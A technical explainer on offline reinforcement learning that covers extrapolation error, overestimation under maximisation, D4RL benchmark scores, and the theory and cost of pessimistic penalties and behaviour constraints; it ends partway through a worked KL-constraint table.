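# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and the cost of over-conservative value estimates

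## Learning from a fixed dataset, and why values come out too high

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, on a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes. The agent never acts in the world while it learns. This suits fields where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as examples.

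An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot test its value estimates by acting on them. If it overrates an action that the dataset does not contain, nothing in training corrects the error. Most methods therefore use pessimism (also called "conservatism", mainly in the names of methods). They deliberately estimate low values where the data are sparse, or they keep the agent close to the behaviour in the dataset. An agent that is too pessimistic will pass over good options that the data could have supported.

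### States, actions and values

In a driver's commute, for example, the *state* is the junction where the car is, and the *action* is the road the driver takes out of it. Each action yields a *reward*, a number, which here is minus the minutes spent on that road. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The agent looks for a policy with a high *return*, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step until it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one.

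The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy picks there. For the driver, the time to work via High Street is the time along High Street plus the time from the junction at its far end. A *Bellman backup* computes the right-hand side of the equation from the current estimates and moves the left-hand side towards the result. Using one estimate to build the training target for another is called *bootstrapping*. With exact backups this is harmless, since repeating them leads to the true Q-function, as Levine and colleagues explain.

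Q-learning, the classic algorithm, aims at the best policy directly and so puts the best available next action into the target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

A robot's motor commands are continuous, so an algorithm cannot check every action to find the one with the highest Q-value. *Actor-critic* methods replace this search with two neural networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that outputs an action. Training moves the actor towards actions that the critic scores higher, including any that the critic overrates.

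In ordinary online learning, the agent drives, records what happened, learns from it and drives again. Off-policy algorithms also reuse old experience from a store called a replay buffer, but the agent keeps adding to it. In offline learning the buffer is fixed, so the commuter has to learn from somebody else's logbook without driving. The policy that person followed is called the *behaviour policy*, and it may be a mixture of several policies.

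### How a guess becomes a target

Suppose the logbook shows that High Street leads from junction A to junction B in 5 minutes, and that the main road from B takes 10 more. Mill Lane also leaves B, but nobody ever drove it. The backup for High Street uses the highest value among the roads out of B, so the network has to estimate a value for Mill Lane as well. With no record of that road, it extrapolates from other lanes, which happened to be quick, and outputs −4. The maximum is then −4 instead of −10, so High Street's target becomes −9 where the data support −15 (ignoring the discount). At the next backup, the error spreads to the junctions that lead to A.

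Mill Lane may be a dead end, but the learner can't discover this from the logbook, because it updates values only for recorded state-action pairs. It uses Mill Lane's value to compute targets for other pairs, but has no target with which to correct that value. Mill Lane at junction B is an *out-of-distribution action*, one that the dataset rarely or never contains in that state.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this mistake *extrapolation error*, meaning the error in Q-values at state-action pairs that the data do not cover. They trace it to several related causes. The simplest is missing data, as with Mill Lane. Another is chance, since a road with two entries in the logbook, both on days of green lights, will look faster than it is. A third is the training loss, which weights each pair by how often it occurs in the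 dataset, so the network may fit the old driver's favourite roads well but poorly fit the roads that a new policy would use.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that for the simplest kind of agent, which keeps a table with one entry per state-action pair, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different environment. In that environment, every recorded action leads to its recorded outcomes at their recorded frequencies, and every unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its starting value in the table. If the commuter's table starts with zeros, each road that nobody drove is treated as instant arrival at the office. A neural network replaces the starting value with a generalisation from similar cases, which is often a better guess but still a guess.

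An agent can still choose badly when its value estimates are correct for every recorded state-action pair. The same paper gives a toy example with two states and two actions, in which only action $a_1$ in state $s_0$ gives a reward, of 1. The dataset contains the two moves of the optimal cycle, $a_1$ in $s_0$ and then $a_0$ in $s_1$. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of that action in nearby states. It gets both recorded values right (about 50.25 and 49.75 with $\gamma = 0.99$). But it has only one example of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. Action $a_1$ therefore has the higher estimate in both, and the agent keeps choosing it in $s_1$, where it gets no reward.

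### Why the errors lean upwards

Taking the maximum of several value estimates biases the result upward, even if the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. Suppose an agent has ten actions in every state, each with a true value of exactly 1 (a reward of 0.01 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$ produces this). If each estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected value of the highest of the ten estimates is about 2.54, or 1.54 above the true value.

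The backup then multiplies this bias by 0.99 and passes it to the preceding state-action pair. If errors of the same size come on top of the inflated values at every backup, the bias $B$ in the backed-up value settles where

$$B = 0.99\,(B + 1.54), \qquad\text{so}\qquad B \approx 152.$$

It reaches about 15 after ten backups and about 97 after a hundred. The agent eventually estimates a return of roughly 153 for actions worth 1.

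The example assumes that all ten actions are equally good, that their errors are independent, that new errors of the same size arise at each step, and that no recorded data correct the values. In real training, the bias can be smaller for several reasons. A network gives similar actions similar values, so its errors are correlated and ten actions may behave like three or four. If one action is far better than the rest, it will usually have the highest estimate despite the noise. Real rewards also anchor the values of recorded actions. But the bias can be larger too, because a robot has far more than ten actions to choose from and errors can grow along with the values. The figure of 152 therefore illustrates how a small bias compounds and is not a forecast for a particular system.

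The mechanism is not in dispute. Fujimoto and colleagues also explain that extrapolation error need not be positive, but that maximisation turns it into persistent overestimation. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) attributes the difference from supervised learning to bootstrapping. A supervised learner fits observed targets, whereas a reinforcement learner fits targets made from its own estimates, and the biases compound over the steps.

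### A standard agent on another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They worked mainly with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and used DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients), a standard actor-critic method. DDPG learns off-policy, so in principle it should be able to learn from data collected by any policy. In each of three settings, one DDPG agent collected the data, and a second, starting from random weights, learned from it without interacting with the simulator.

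- *Final buffer*: the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, for variety. The second agent then learned from all the stored transitions.
- *Concurrent*: both agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing buffer, which only the first agent filled.
- *Imitation*: a fully trained agent acted as the expert and recorded a million transitions for the second agent to learn from.

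The experiments used five random seeds and compared the critic's estimates with the discounted returns the policy earned from sampled starting points. The second agent did much worse than the first in every setting, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. It failed to learn even in the imitation setting, where the data came from an expert. The critic had extrapolated high values for actions the expert would not have taken, so the agent soon began to choose them.

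The concurrent setting is the most informative because the two agents shared an algorithm and a dataset. The passive agent still performed worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. Neither poor data nor a poor method can explain this difference. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a difference between the two initial policies, and hence between the states they would visit, was enough to trigger the error.

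The active agent is protected because it acts on its mistakes. If its critic overrates an action, the actor moves towards that action, the agent tries it, and a low reward enters the buffer. The next backups then lower the value. Overestimation even helps somewhat here, since it leads the agent to places it knows little about. The online commuter turns into Mill Lane once, finds the dead end and records it. The passive agent's actor also moves towards the overrated action, but no new data arrives to correct the inflated value, which continues to be used in the targets for neighbouring values.

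Standard algorithms can sometimes learn from offline data. Plain DDPG learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from just 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour. Random actions explore such small spaces well enough to leave few gaps where the algorithm must extrapolate. Success depends on *coverage*, which is how well the dataset includes the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Batch-constrained Q-learning, the remedy in the same paper, keeps the agent to actions like those in the dataset. Other remedies subtract a penalty from uncertain values.

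### D4RL and its scores

Comparing such remedies requires shared datasets, which usually come from the *D4RL* benchmark (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Its best-known tasks use three simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah. Each robot comes with datasets of different quality.

- *Random*: a million steps from an untrained policy.
- *Medium*: a million steps from a policy whose online training stopped early.
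- *Medium-replay*: everything in the replay buffer up to the point where the policy reached the medium level, about 200,000 steps for Hopper and 100,000 for each of the other two.
- *Medium-expert*: two million steps, half of them from an expert and half from a weaker policy.

D4RL also contains harder tasks, including AntMaze and Adroit. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand must open doors or hammer nails, in some cases learning from 25 human demonstrations. The mazes test *stitching*, which means joining parts of different recorded paths into a new route. For example, if one path runs from X to Y and another from Y to Z, a good learner can get from X to Z even if no recorded path does. An agent that only copies whole recorded paths cannot do this, which is one reason to estimate values.

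To make tasks comparable, Fu and colleagues rescale returns:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A normalized score of 0 is the average return of an agent that acts at random, and 100 is that of a reference expert. On Hopper, where the expert's return is 3,234.3, a raw return of 923.5 becomes a score of 29.0. An agent can score below 0 if it does worse than random, or above 100 if it beats the expert.

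Their first results include a comparison of soft actor-critic and behavioural cloning. Soft actor-critic is another standard online algorithm, which they ran offline with no added pessimism. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions and ignores the rewards.

| Dataset | Soft actor-critic, offline | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 30.5 | 2.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium | −4.3 | 36.1 |
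| halfcheetah-medium-replay | −2.4 | 38.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 29.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 1.6 | 111.9 |

On six of these seven datasets, the algorithm that uses the rewards performs worse than the one that ignores them, often by a wide margin. This is the same failure Fujimoto and colleagues found, but with a different algorithm and a larger set of data.

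*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) calls D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark", but D4RL's software is no longer maintained. The Minari library regenerates many of D4RL's tasks on current simulators, though the new data are not identical to the old. It also offers a separate set of locomotion datasets with stronger reference experts, whose returns are 1.34 times those of D4RL's experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A score of 100 on these datasets means a higher return than it does on D4RL, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

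### The opposite error

One row of the table, halfcheetah-random, shows the opposite result, with soft actor-critic scoring 30.5 without any pessimism and cloning scoring 2.1. Imitating random behaviour produces a poor policy, but random actions provide varied data for a learner that can depart from them. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which stays close to the data by design, scored 2.2 on the same dataset. Fu and colleagues had expected that methods tied to the behaviour policy might fail when the data contain poor trajectories.

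This opposite error, called *over-conservatism*, is pessimism so strong that the policy gives up return it could have obtained from the same data. An over-conservative commuter stays on the main road because most of the logbook's entries are for it, although three entries show a side street that saves six minutes. The halfcheetah-random scores are only weak evidence of this problem, since they average three seeds and the two algorithms differ in more than their caution. The scores are also not evidence against pessimism in general, because conservative Q-learning, which pushes down the values of unrecorded actions, reached 35.4 on that dataset, more than the learner with no pessimism.

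## The pessimism principle and its trade-off in theory

An agent that follows the pessimism principle subtracts from each value estimate a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest remaining value. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the principle as advice: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be."

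Online algorithms often add a bonus to uncertain actions so that the agent tries them. The offline penalty can have the same form as this bonus, with the sign flipped.

The simplest setting for studying this is the *multi-armed bandit*, which has one state and one decision. Each action, or "arm" (as on a slot machine), has an unknown average reward. There is no next state and so no bootstrapping. Chance is the only source of error, but it is enough to mislead an agent.

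### A choice between two arms

Suppose the dataset holds 100 pulls of arm A, with an average reward of 0.5, and 4 pulls of arm B, with an average of 0.8. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. A *greedy* agent takes the arm with the higher average, which is B. A pessimistic agent subtracts $c/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of pulls and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty:

$$\text{A: } 0.5 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.5 - 0.1c, \qquad \text{B: } 0.8 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.8 - 0.5c$$

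The two are equal at $c = 0.75$, where both come to 0.425. With a smaller $c$ the agent takes B, and with a larger one it takes A. Whether A is the better choice depends on B's true mean, which four pulls don't reveal. If A's true mean is 0.5, the expected rewards are these:

| | $c$ below 0.75 (takes B) | $c$ above 0.75 (takes A) |
|---|---|---|
| B's true mean is 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B's true mean is 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

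The stronger penalty gains 0.2 in the first case and loses 0.2 in the second. The loss is over-conservatism on the smallest possible scale.

The square root comes from statistics, since the error of an average shrinks with the root of the sample size. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact for rewards between 0 and 1: the chance that an average exceeds the true mean by $c/\sqrt{n}$ or more is at most $e^{-2c^2}$. That is about 32% at $c = 0.75$ and 14% at $c = 1$. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the inequality to set the penalty for an arm $a$ with $N(a)$ pulls:

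$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ is the failure probability the user accepts. With two arms, $c$ is above 0.83 for every $\delta$ below 1, so the agent always picks A in the example. Their main theorem sets $\delta$ to one over the size of the dataset, which makes $c$ about 1.74. Arm B would then need 14 pulls with the same average before the agent picked it.

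The greedy rule gets worse as the number of rarely pulled arms grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit whose best arm always pays 0.5, while every other arm pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If the dataset has many pulls of the best arm and only one of each of the others, there is a good chance that one of the others paid 1 on its only pull, and the greedy rule picks it. They also prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a bandit where the best arm supplies about 91% of the data and the greedy choice still earns almost 0.3 less than the best arm on average.

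The guarantee for the pessimistic rule has a short proof, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, regard as folklore. Write $\mu$ for an arm's true mean, $\hat\mu$ for its average in the data and $b$ for its penalty, and suppose that every true mean lies within $b$ of its average. If the agent picks arm $i$ and the best arm is $*$, then

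$$\mu_* - \mu_i \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_i - b_i) \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_* - b_*) \;\le\; 2b_*$$

The first step holds because the true mean of arm $i$ is at least its penalised average, and the second because arm $i$ had the highest penalised average. The last holds because the best arm's penalised average is at most $2b_*$ below its true mean. The bound depends only on the best arm's penalty, so having little data on the other arms does not weaken it. With $c = 1.74$, the agent loses at most 0.35 if A is the best arm. If B is the best arm, the bound is 1.74, which guarantees nothing when rewards are at most 1.

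### Pessimistic value iteration

Problems with many steps add bootstrapping, so the penalty has to cover the error in a whole Bellman backup. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse this for episodes of fixed length $H$, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. Write $\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1}$ for the exact backup at step $h$, computed from an estimated value $\hat V_{h+1}$ of the next state, and $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1}$ for the version that the agent estimates from data. A function $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is an *uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

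$$\left|(\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\right| \le \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

for all states, actions and steps at once. It is an error bar on the backup, and $\xi$ is the accepted chance that some error bar is too short.

Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Set the value of everything after the last step to zero.
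2. At step $h$, estimate the backup for each state and action, and subtract $\Gamma_h$.
3. Clip the result to lie between 0 and $H-h+1$, the most reward that the remaining steps can yield.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result. Its value becomes $\hat V_h$, which the agent uses for the backup at step $h-1$.

The commuter's logbook has no entry for Mill Lane, so the penalty there is large enough to outweigh the optimistic guess of −4. The target for High Street then uses the main road's −10 minus a small penalty, so the error does not spread.

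To show why the subtraction works, Jin and colleagues split the policy's *suboptimality*, the return it gives up compared with the optimal policy. Let $\iota_h = \mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1} - \hat Q_h$ be the amount by which the agent's Q-value falls below the exact backup, so that a negative $\iota$ is an overestimate. For a learned policy $\hat\pi$ and an optimal policy $\pi^*$, the suboptimality equals

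$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\langle \hat Q_h,\; \pi^*_h - \hat\pi_h\rangle\right]$$

They call the first sum *spurious correlation*. It adds up the overestimates along the learned policy's path. Unbiased errors would average out to zero along the path of a policy chosen without looking at the data. But the agent derives its policy from the same data that produced the errors, so it favors actions whose values happen to be overestimated. This is why the highest estimate among the ten equal actions in the previous section was 1.54 too high.

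The second sum, *intrinsic uncertainty*, adds up the underestimates along the optimal policy's path. The environment determines that path, so errors in a particular dataset don't change it. The last sum, *optimisation error*, compares the two policies using the agent's own Q-values. It is zero or negative whenever the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Subtracting $\Gamma_h$ removes the spurious correlation. As long as the error bars hold, no Q-value exceeds its exact backup, so the first sum cannot be positive. The cost appears in the second sum. The estimated backup may already be too low by $\Gamma_h$ through bad luck, and the agent then subtracts $\Gamma_h$ again. The result is

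$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The same error bars give a bound for an agent with no penalty, which is the sum of $\Gamma_h$ along the optimal path plus the sum of $\Gamma_h$ along the learned policy's path. Pessimism replaces the second sum with another copy of the first. This helps a lot if the data cover the optimal path and estimation errors would have led the unpenalized agent away from it. It is a poor trade if the data contain little of the optimal path.

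### One well-covered policy is enough

In a deterministic environment with a tabular agent, each step's contribution to the bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the dataset contains the optimal policy's action at that step. A commuter choosing a route from someone else's logbook therefore needs plenty of entries for the roads on the best route. Entries for other roads don't affect the guarantee, and the commuter doesn't need to know in advance which entries matter. The commuter can also do better than the person who kept the logbook, who may have spent most days on a slow road.

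Rashidinejad and colleagues turn this into a measure of coverage, *single-policy concentrability*. For a policy $\pi$, it is the smallest number $C^\pi$ such that

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the (discounted) share of time that $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of that pair in the data. If the data come from the optimal policy itself, its coefficient $C^*$ is 1. In the two-arm example, treating the recorded frequencies as $\mu$, the coefficient is 1.04 for always pulling A and 26 for always pulling B.

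Many earlier analyses required a finite coefficient for the worst policy imaginable, so the dataset had to include everything that any policy might do. For the pessimistic rule, one covered policy will do. In a bandit, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that its expected loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* \log(2N|\mathcal{A}|)}{N}}$$

with $N$ samples, once $N$ is large enough relative to $C^*$. The same holds against any other covered policy, with that policy's coefficient in place of $C^*$. If the optimal policy is missing from the data, the agent can still match the best policy that is there.

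For problems with many steps and $S$ states, their bound (for most values of $C^*$, and ignoring constants and logarithms) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the power of $1-\gamma$ alone multiplies the bound by 100,000. Returns in this setting cannot exceed 100, and reducing the bound to 10 would take about $10^8 \times S C^*$ samples. A practitioner can use the formula to decide which kind of data to look for, but not to predict the return from a dataset of a million steps.

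No algorithm can remove the dependence on coverage. Jin and colleagues prove this for linear environments, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. For any algorithm, there is a linear environment and a dataset for which the expected suboptimality is at least a constant fraction of the intrinsic uncertainty. However, their upper and lower bounds differ by the scale of the penalty, which matters when choosing how large the penalty should be.

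### Overestimates count everywhere, underestimates only at the top

Buckman and colleagues reach the same principle from a more general inequality, which has nothing to do with states or rewards. Somebody wants the option $x$ with the highest true score $f(x)$, but can only see an estimated score $\hat f(x)$. If $x^*$ is the truly best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate, then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x\Big([f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)]\Big) + \sup_x\Big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\Big)$$

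The supremum is the largest overestimate of any option, so one greatly overestimated option can lead to a bad choice. The infimum is small as long as one option is nearly as good as the best and not badly underestimated. Underestimating the other options, good or bad, does no harm.

In reinforcement learning, the options are policies, and they far outnumber the data points. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks have a pyramid of policies, with many bad ones, fewer mediocre ones and very few good ones, and that the values of most policies are uncertain. An agent without pessimism will overrate some of these policies and choose one of them, which will probably be bad. The pyramid is an assumption about typical tasks, not a theorem, but it fits the poor results of soft actor-critic on most of the D4RL datasets in the previous section.

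Their bound for a pessimistic agent shows both sides of the trade. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy, $u(\pi)$ a bound on the error in its estimated return, and $\alpha$ a penalty weight between 0 (no pessimism) and 1 (subtract the full error bound). With high probability,

$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; \inf_\pi\Big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\sup_\pi u(\pi)$$

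Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the supremum, which depends on the most uncertain policy, and increases the infimum, which depends on one good policy. If arm A is the better arm and the error bounds are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, the overall bound falls from 0.6 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.2 at $\alpha = 1$.

Buckman and colleagues add that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes. The bound alone doesn't show this, because no policy is more uncertain than the most uncertain one, so raising $\alpha$ towards 1 can only tighten the bound or leave it unchanged. The reason to stop earlier is that actual returns are usually better than the worst case. If $\alpha = 1$ stands for the penalty of $c = 1.74$ in the two-arm example, the agent switches from B to A at $\alpha \approx 0.43$. If B is really worth 0.7, every $\alpha$ above 0.43 loses 0.2 in return, even as the guarantee improves. A penalty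 beyond $\alpha = 1$ exceeds the largest plausible error, so it adds no protection against overestimates, and it further favours well-recorded policies over good ones with little data.

The form of the penalty matters as well as its weight. What Buckman and colleagues call *proximal* algorithms penalise a policy for its distance from the behaviour policy. They show that this is pessimism with the crudest possible error bound, which treats every action as maximally uncertain, however often it appears in the data. The penalty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so these algorithms may not find the optimal policy even with unlimited data. In their formulation, the agent only imitates the behaviour policy once the penalty weight $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

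Their experiments broadly follow these predictions. In a small grid world, they compared the methods on datasets of up to 200,000 samples, and penalties based on uncertainty did best. They also trained neural networks on 500,000 transitions from each of four simplified Atari games, where the pessimistic agent could imitate near-optimal data and improve somewhat on more random data. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic agent barely improved on imitation, while the agent without any penalty came close to optimal when the data was moderately random.

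### Optimism has the same worst case

The results so far seem to settle the matter in favour of pessimism, at least in principle. Xiao and colleagues dispute that. They study bandits in which each arm $i$ has a fixed number of samples $n_i$, and rules that pick the arm with the highest index

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{w}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

A negative $w$ gives the pessimistic rule, a zero $w$ gives the greedy rule, and a positive $w$ gives an optimistic rule that prefers uncertain arms. An algorithm is *minimax optimal* if its loss on the worst possible problem is as small as any algorithm can achieve. Let $\beta$ be the width of a standard confidence interval. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule with $w$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their worst-case loss is of the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of samples for the arm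 with the fewest.

Greedy choice is optimal here, even though Rashidinejad and colleagues showed it failing badly, because Xiao and colleagues take the worst case over a different set of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only bandits whose best arm is well covered. Xiao and colleagues allow the best arm to be the one with the fewest samples, and no rule has a strong worst-case guarantee on such problems. In the two-arm example, a rule that takes A does badly if B is worth 0.7, and a rule that takes B does badly if B is worth 0.3, so the worst case alone doesn't show which rule is better.

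On individual problems the rules differ a great deal. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good arm has many samples. The optimistic rule does well if all the bad arms have many samples, because it then moves on to something it knows less about, which must be better. The second condition is harder to meet when there are many arms. Suppose that a random $m$ out of $k$ arms have unlimited samples and the rest have one each. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule then has the lower regret bound with probability at least

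$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

That fraction is one half for two arms, but 251/252 for ten arms of which five are well recorded. Because this compares upper bounds rather than actual losses, they also ran simulations. With two arms, the pessimistic and optimistic rules were each best on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule was best rose towards 1. Pessimism probably has a larger advantage on real datasets, since a behaviour policy with any skill records good arms more often than bad ones.

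Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline learning algorithm can do nearly as well on every problem as the best reasonable algorithm for that problem, although such algorithms exist for online bandits in the limit of many samples. Their proof uses a pair of two-armed problems that differ only in which arm is better. A rule that favours the first arm excels on one problem and fails on the other. The rule that treats both arms alike is the best compromise, but on each problem it does worse than the rule that favours the better arm, by a factor that grows without limit as data accumulate.

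Pessimism does outperform the greedy and optimistic rules under a third criterion, which weights each problem by its difficulty. Xiao and colleagues divide the loss by the expected error in estimating the best arm's value when that arm is already known. By this measure, the pessimistic rule stays within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the ideal, where $n$ is the total number of samples, while the ratio for the greedy and optimistic rules has no upper limit. In the two-arm example, the error is roughly 0.1 if A is the best arm and 0.5 if B is, so a loss of 0.2 counts as 2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

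The criterion therefore gives heavy weight to losses that the data could have prevented and little weight to other losses. Those other losses include missing a good but rarely recorded arm, which is the loss that over-conservatism causes. Xiao and colleagues call their result a characterisation of pessimism. It shows what a person must care about for pessimism to be the right choice, and someone who expects rarely tried actions to be good may reasonably care about something else. A Bayesian, for instance, would average over plausible environments instead of guarding against the worst.

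### The size of the penalty

None of these theorems gives a single best penalty for a given dataset. The minimax result of Xiao and colleagues does not distinguish between values of $w$ in a wide range, including those with the opposite sign. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for bandits, the right penalty size depends on where the data came from.

Suppose the best arm supplies two thirds of the samples. Copying the most frequent arm then almost always picks the best one, with an expected loss below 0.00001 after 200 samples. A pessimistic rule with a huge penalty also picks the most frequent arm, because the arm with the most samples has the smallest penalty. But for its loss to shrink as fast, the penalty must grow as a power of the sample size. If the best arm supplies only a sixth of the data, a penalty that large loses the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ guarantee, which a modest penalty keeps.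 No setting of $\delta$ is optimal in both situations, and which situation applies is unknown.

The conflict is milder in richer problems. Once there are at least two contexts (states that call for separate decisions), Rashidinejad and colleagues find that a single formula achieves the best possible rate for every $C^*$, up to logarithms. They conjecture that this extends to problems with many steps. A *rate*, however, describes how the loss shrinks as data accumulate and ignores constant factors, and a practitioner who sets a penalty weight is choosing precisely such a factor. Their formula for several contexts is

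$$b(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2000\,\log(2S|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}$$

With two contexts, two actions, 100,000 samples and $\delta$ set to one over the sample size, an action must appear more than 27,000 times in a context before its penalty drops below 1, the full range of the reward. The constant 2000 in the penalty is there to make the proof work and isn't a recommended setting.

Jin and colleagues' penalty for linear environments has a similar problem. Its scale is $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $H$ the number of steps per episode, $K$ the number of recorded episodes and $c$ an unspecified constant. In an environment with ten state-action pairs, a separate feature for each, and 100 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes that cover all pairs equally would give a penalty of about 141 on each action if $c = 1$ and $\xi = 0.05$. No episode can return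 more than 100, so the algorithm would clip every value to zero and have no basis for preferring one action to another. Splitting the data between steps reduces the factor $d$ to $\sqrt{d}$, but the proof still leaves $c$ unspecified.

Recent surveys report more progress on rates than on such questions. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Joshua Steier reviews results from 2018 to 2025 and treats coverage as the binding constraint on offline learning. He advises practitioners to estimate coverage before deploying a policy, and to hold off if it is poor. Existing offline guarantees assume that the chosen class of functions can represent the true values exactly, and Steier calls the case where it cannot "poorly understood". This gap affects penalties because an error bar that accounts only for sampling noise is too short in that case, and it is unclear how much to add. Rawat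 (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes more generally that theory in reinforcement learning trails empirical success, often by years.

Neural networks make the difficulty worse because they don't provide visit counts. A robot may never visit exactly the same state twice, so $N(s,a)$ is 0 or 1 almost everywhere and the formulas above are of no practical use. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues saw no usable error bound for networks except the trivial one that proximal algorithms are based on. Practical methods therefore use substitutes, such as distance from the behaviour policy or, in conservative Q-learning, an extra training term that yields a lower bound on values. These methods leave the user to set the weight of the penalty, which is hard to choose from the data alone. As Buckman and colleagues point out, tuning it means testing each resulting policy in the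 environment, which the offline setting rules out.

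## Keeping the policy close to the data

A *behaviour constraint* keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, so training rarely depends on the value of an action outside the data. It needs no visit counts, so it also works with neural networks. There are several ways to measure closeness, and the choice of measure affects how much the constraint reduces the policy's return.

### One decision with two actions

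Suppose a dataset covers a single decision with two possible actions. The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ took action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1. The actions' true values are 1 and 2 respectively, and the critic has estimated both correctly. Always taking action 2 earns 2, while imitating the data earns 1.1 on average.

A common constraint penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy then maximises

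$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ is zero, apart from a constant $\nu$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$Q(a) - \tau\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(a) = \frac{\pi_b(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_b(a')\,e^{Q(a')/\tau}}$$

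The odds of action 2 against action 1 are therefore $e^{1/\tau}/9$.

| $\tau$ | Probability of action 2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.94 |
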